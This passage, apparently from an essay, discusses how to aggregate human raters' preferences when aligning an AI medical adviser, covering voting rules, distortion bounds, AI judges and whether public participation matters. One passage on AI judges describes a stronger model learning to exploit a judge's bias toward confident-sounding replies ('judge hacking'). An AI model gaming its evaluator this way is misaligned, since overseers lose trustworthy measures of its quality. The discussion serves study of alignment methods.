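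Pooling has a weakness too, because adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose the model that writes the candidate answers adds a slightly reworded version of "ask her first", and people are evenly split between the two versions. Each answer now faces three others, for a total of 69 comparisons per answer. Waiting wins 37 of its comparisons and each version of asking wins 36.5, so waiting moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

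Developers can also choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) derives training formulas that correspond to different voting rules. Retraining with each formula would show how much the choice of rule changes the disclosure rate. It wouldn't show which rule is right, because that depends partly on how much a developer values compromise. The Borda count, for example, tends to favour answers that nobody strongly objects to, and critics say these are often bland.

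### Finding out whether a protocol silences a group

Swapping a group's members for people who hold the opposite view, while leaving the rest of the panel unchanged, can show whether the group has any influence. If the verdicts change when the protocol keeps every rating but not under majority voting, majority voting is removing the group's influence. The test needs many cases, including some that divide the other members closely, because any group can be outvoted in a single case. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups.

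A protocol can also undercount a group in a way that the comparisons themselves conceal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one answer while the majority has only a mild preference against it. Suppose a fifth of patients get a benefit of 1 from a frank reply and nothing from any other. The remaining four-fifths get nothing from the frank reply and 0.1 from each of the others. People choose by a Bradley–Terry formula in which someone with a difference of 1 at stake picks their preferred reply 99% of the time, and someone with a difference of 0.1 picks it 62% of the time. The frank reply then wins

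$$0.2 \times 0.993 + 0.8 \times 0.378 \approx 50\%$$

of its comparisons. Every other pair of replies also splits evenly, so the data look as if nobody cared. Yet the frank reply gives patients an average benefit of 0.20 and each of the others gives 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues call the possible loss *distortion*. It is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a method actually delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can identify the frank reply from data like these. With many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

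$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ measures how reliably people choose what benefits them more. In the example $s$ is 5, which gives a limit of about 2.5. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method that looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, achieves this limit. Standard RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$ when training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

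An experimenter who swaps overseers but records only one choice from each person will miss differences in how strongly they care. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish people who don't care from people who care a great deal but are evenly divided. Ratings of how much each answer matters would also help, if the developer records who gave them.

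A system can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that can give different groups different answers, and tested it on human ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-back ratings to check how satisfied each group was. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under the new method. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's own best fixed choice would have given it 28% more benefit. A developer who sets aside some ratings from each group before training can run the same check on any system.

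### Moving from whole answers to parts

A company that plans to keep its raters can have them judge the same kinds of cases under both protocols. If it might also change the raters, it needs the crossed design.

The verdicts could change even if decomposition changed no one's influence and improved no one's judgment. Conitzer and colleagues mention the known problem that votes on connected questions can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose three overseers all think that a doctor should tell the patient now only if the finding is reliable and she wants to know.

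| Overseer | Is the finding reliable? | Does she want to know? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Tell |
| Ben | Yes | No | Wait |
| Carla | No | Yes | Wait |

A majority thinks the finding is reliable, and a majority thinks she wants to know, so voting on the parts produces a recommendation to tell her, while voting on the overall verdicts produces a recommendation to wait. All three overseers have the same values and reason correctly from their own beliefs, so the difference comes only from when the vote takes place. The company can detect this by recording each overseer's overall verdict first, then their answers to the parts, and counting the votes both ways.

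Separate swaps can also show which role the output is most sensitive to. If replacing the question writers has five times the effect of replacing the answerers, as in the invented example earlier, the company should have more people review the questions before it spends more on recruiting answerers. But the answerers could matter much more with a new set of questions that leaves more room for opinion.

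### Replacing people with AI judges

Here the company should have people and the AI judge decide the same cases under the protocol it will use, then compare their verdicts both overall and for each group of people. Suppose 70% of people would tell the patient and 30% would wait. An AI judge that always recommends telling agrees with most people on this case, but the minority's view disappears from the training data. If the company had kept individual human labels, 30% of them would have been for waiting.

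An AI judge may also take over decisions that the company thought it had kept. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes between applying a rule for combining preferences and choosing one. If a developer shows a model several patients' conflicting wishes and requests a single recommendation without specifying a rule, the model both chooses the rule and applies it. Two judges that perform equally well with a stated rule may behave quite differently without one, so the company should test them with the instructions it intends to use.

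The result of such a comparison may not hold once the company trains a stronger model against the judge. Suppose the judge gives confident-sounding replies 0.2 points more than equally good cautious ones. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a confident reply by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. This factor is about 1.2 when $\beta = 1$, which a small experiment might not detect, but about 55 when $\beta = 0.05$. A more capable model may also be better at judge hacking, using arguments that the weak model in an experiment couldn't have produced.

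The company therefore needs to repeat the comparison when it trains a more capable model or trains more intensively. It should also hold some human judgments out of training, so people can check whether replies the AI judge rates highly are still good.

### What a share does not establish

A protocol with a small overseer share isn't necessarily neutral. If it recommended waiting whatever anyone said, it would have no overseer effect and still be completely one-sided. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that combining conflicting preferences always requires a value judgment. If replacing the panel changes nothing, the company should look for the values that determine the answers in the rule, the questions and the starting model.

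A large share attributed to overseers does not make the outcome representative either. A protocol that picked one rater and always followed that person would be extremely sensitive to its overseers but would represent only one person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that companies that pool labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimise for an implicit voting rule rather than for society's preferences. A large overseer effect is a reason to recruit carefully, because mistakes in recruitment will show up in the system's behaviour.

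Moral responsibility is separate from attribution. If an experimenter compares the company's physicians with a more similar panel, the overseer share falls, but nobody becomes less responsible for advice the system has already given. Responsibility depends on what people knew, what they chose and what they could have prevented. The company chose both the raters and the protocol and decided to release the system, even if the raters account for most of the variation. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) similarly hold, in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, that if a system's built-in rules coerce its users, the main coercer is whoever set those rules, and the AI is only the means.

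### If the answers stay the same, does it matter who took part?

Suppose the company replaces its physicians with a panel chosen to resemble the public, retrains the adviser, and gets the same answers to all 200 test questions. People disagree about whether the company has gained anything.

Those who think the source of a system's values matters argue that people should have a say in systems that affect them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who has the right to set those objectives and whether the people living under the system accept that authority. Its main example of a technology that can be useful without being legitimate is social media. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that because developers have to justify AI systems to affected people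 who hold different beliefs about value, they should align the systems with principles that come from fair processes.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends job applicants from every group at equal rates. The process could still be unjust if applicants can't correct mistakes and people with disabilities had no part in developing the system. A transparent process also doesn't excuse results that keep disadvantaging one group.

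The opposing view is that a system should be judged by what it does. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can still produce bad ones. On this view, if two panels lead to equally good advice, the company may as well use the cheaper one. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions.

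People who judge by results can still favour wide participation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry cites evidence that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after regaining the right to vote in 1965. Another argument relies on *Condorcet's jury theorem*. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has only a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts, and that it assumes there is a correct answer, which many people doubt when the question is about values.

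Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for participation is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion. Its supporters have to show that an AI's rules can coerce users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that experts could not solve the problem another way. If a hospital offers only one AI adviser and it withholds uncertain findings, a patient might have no practical way to learn about them. If she could easily consult another adviser with different rules, she would not be coerced, even if experts had written the rules of both. Steingrüber and Baum also ask what justifies the rules of the democratic process itself, since some of those affected could reasonably reject them. They lean towards combining expert judgment with public input and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable.

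Someone who judges only by results can take the unchanged answers as a reason to choose the panel on cost, at least for questions like those in the test. Someone who values participation would want to know why the answers didn't change. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) holds that collective control depends partly on how people's input becomes influence over outcomes. The public panel may have happened to agree with the physicians, or the protocol may have given it no way to change the answers. To find out, the company could run the same protocol with a panel that clearly disagrees with the current answers. If the answers still don't change, the public's participation was only symbolic.
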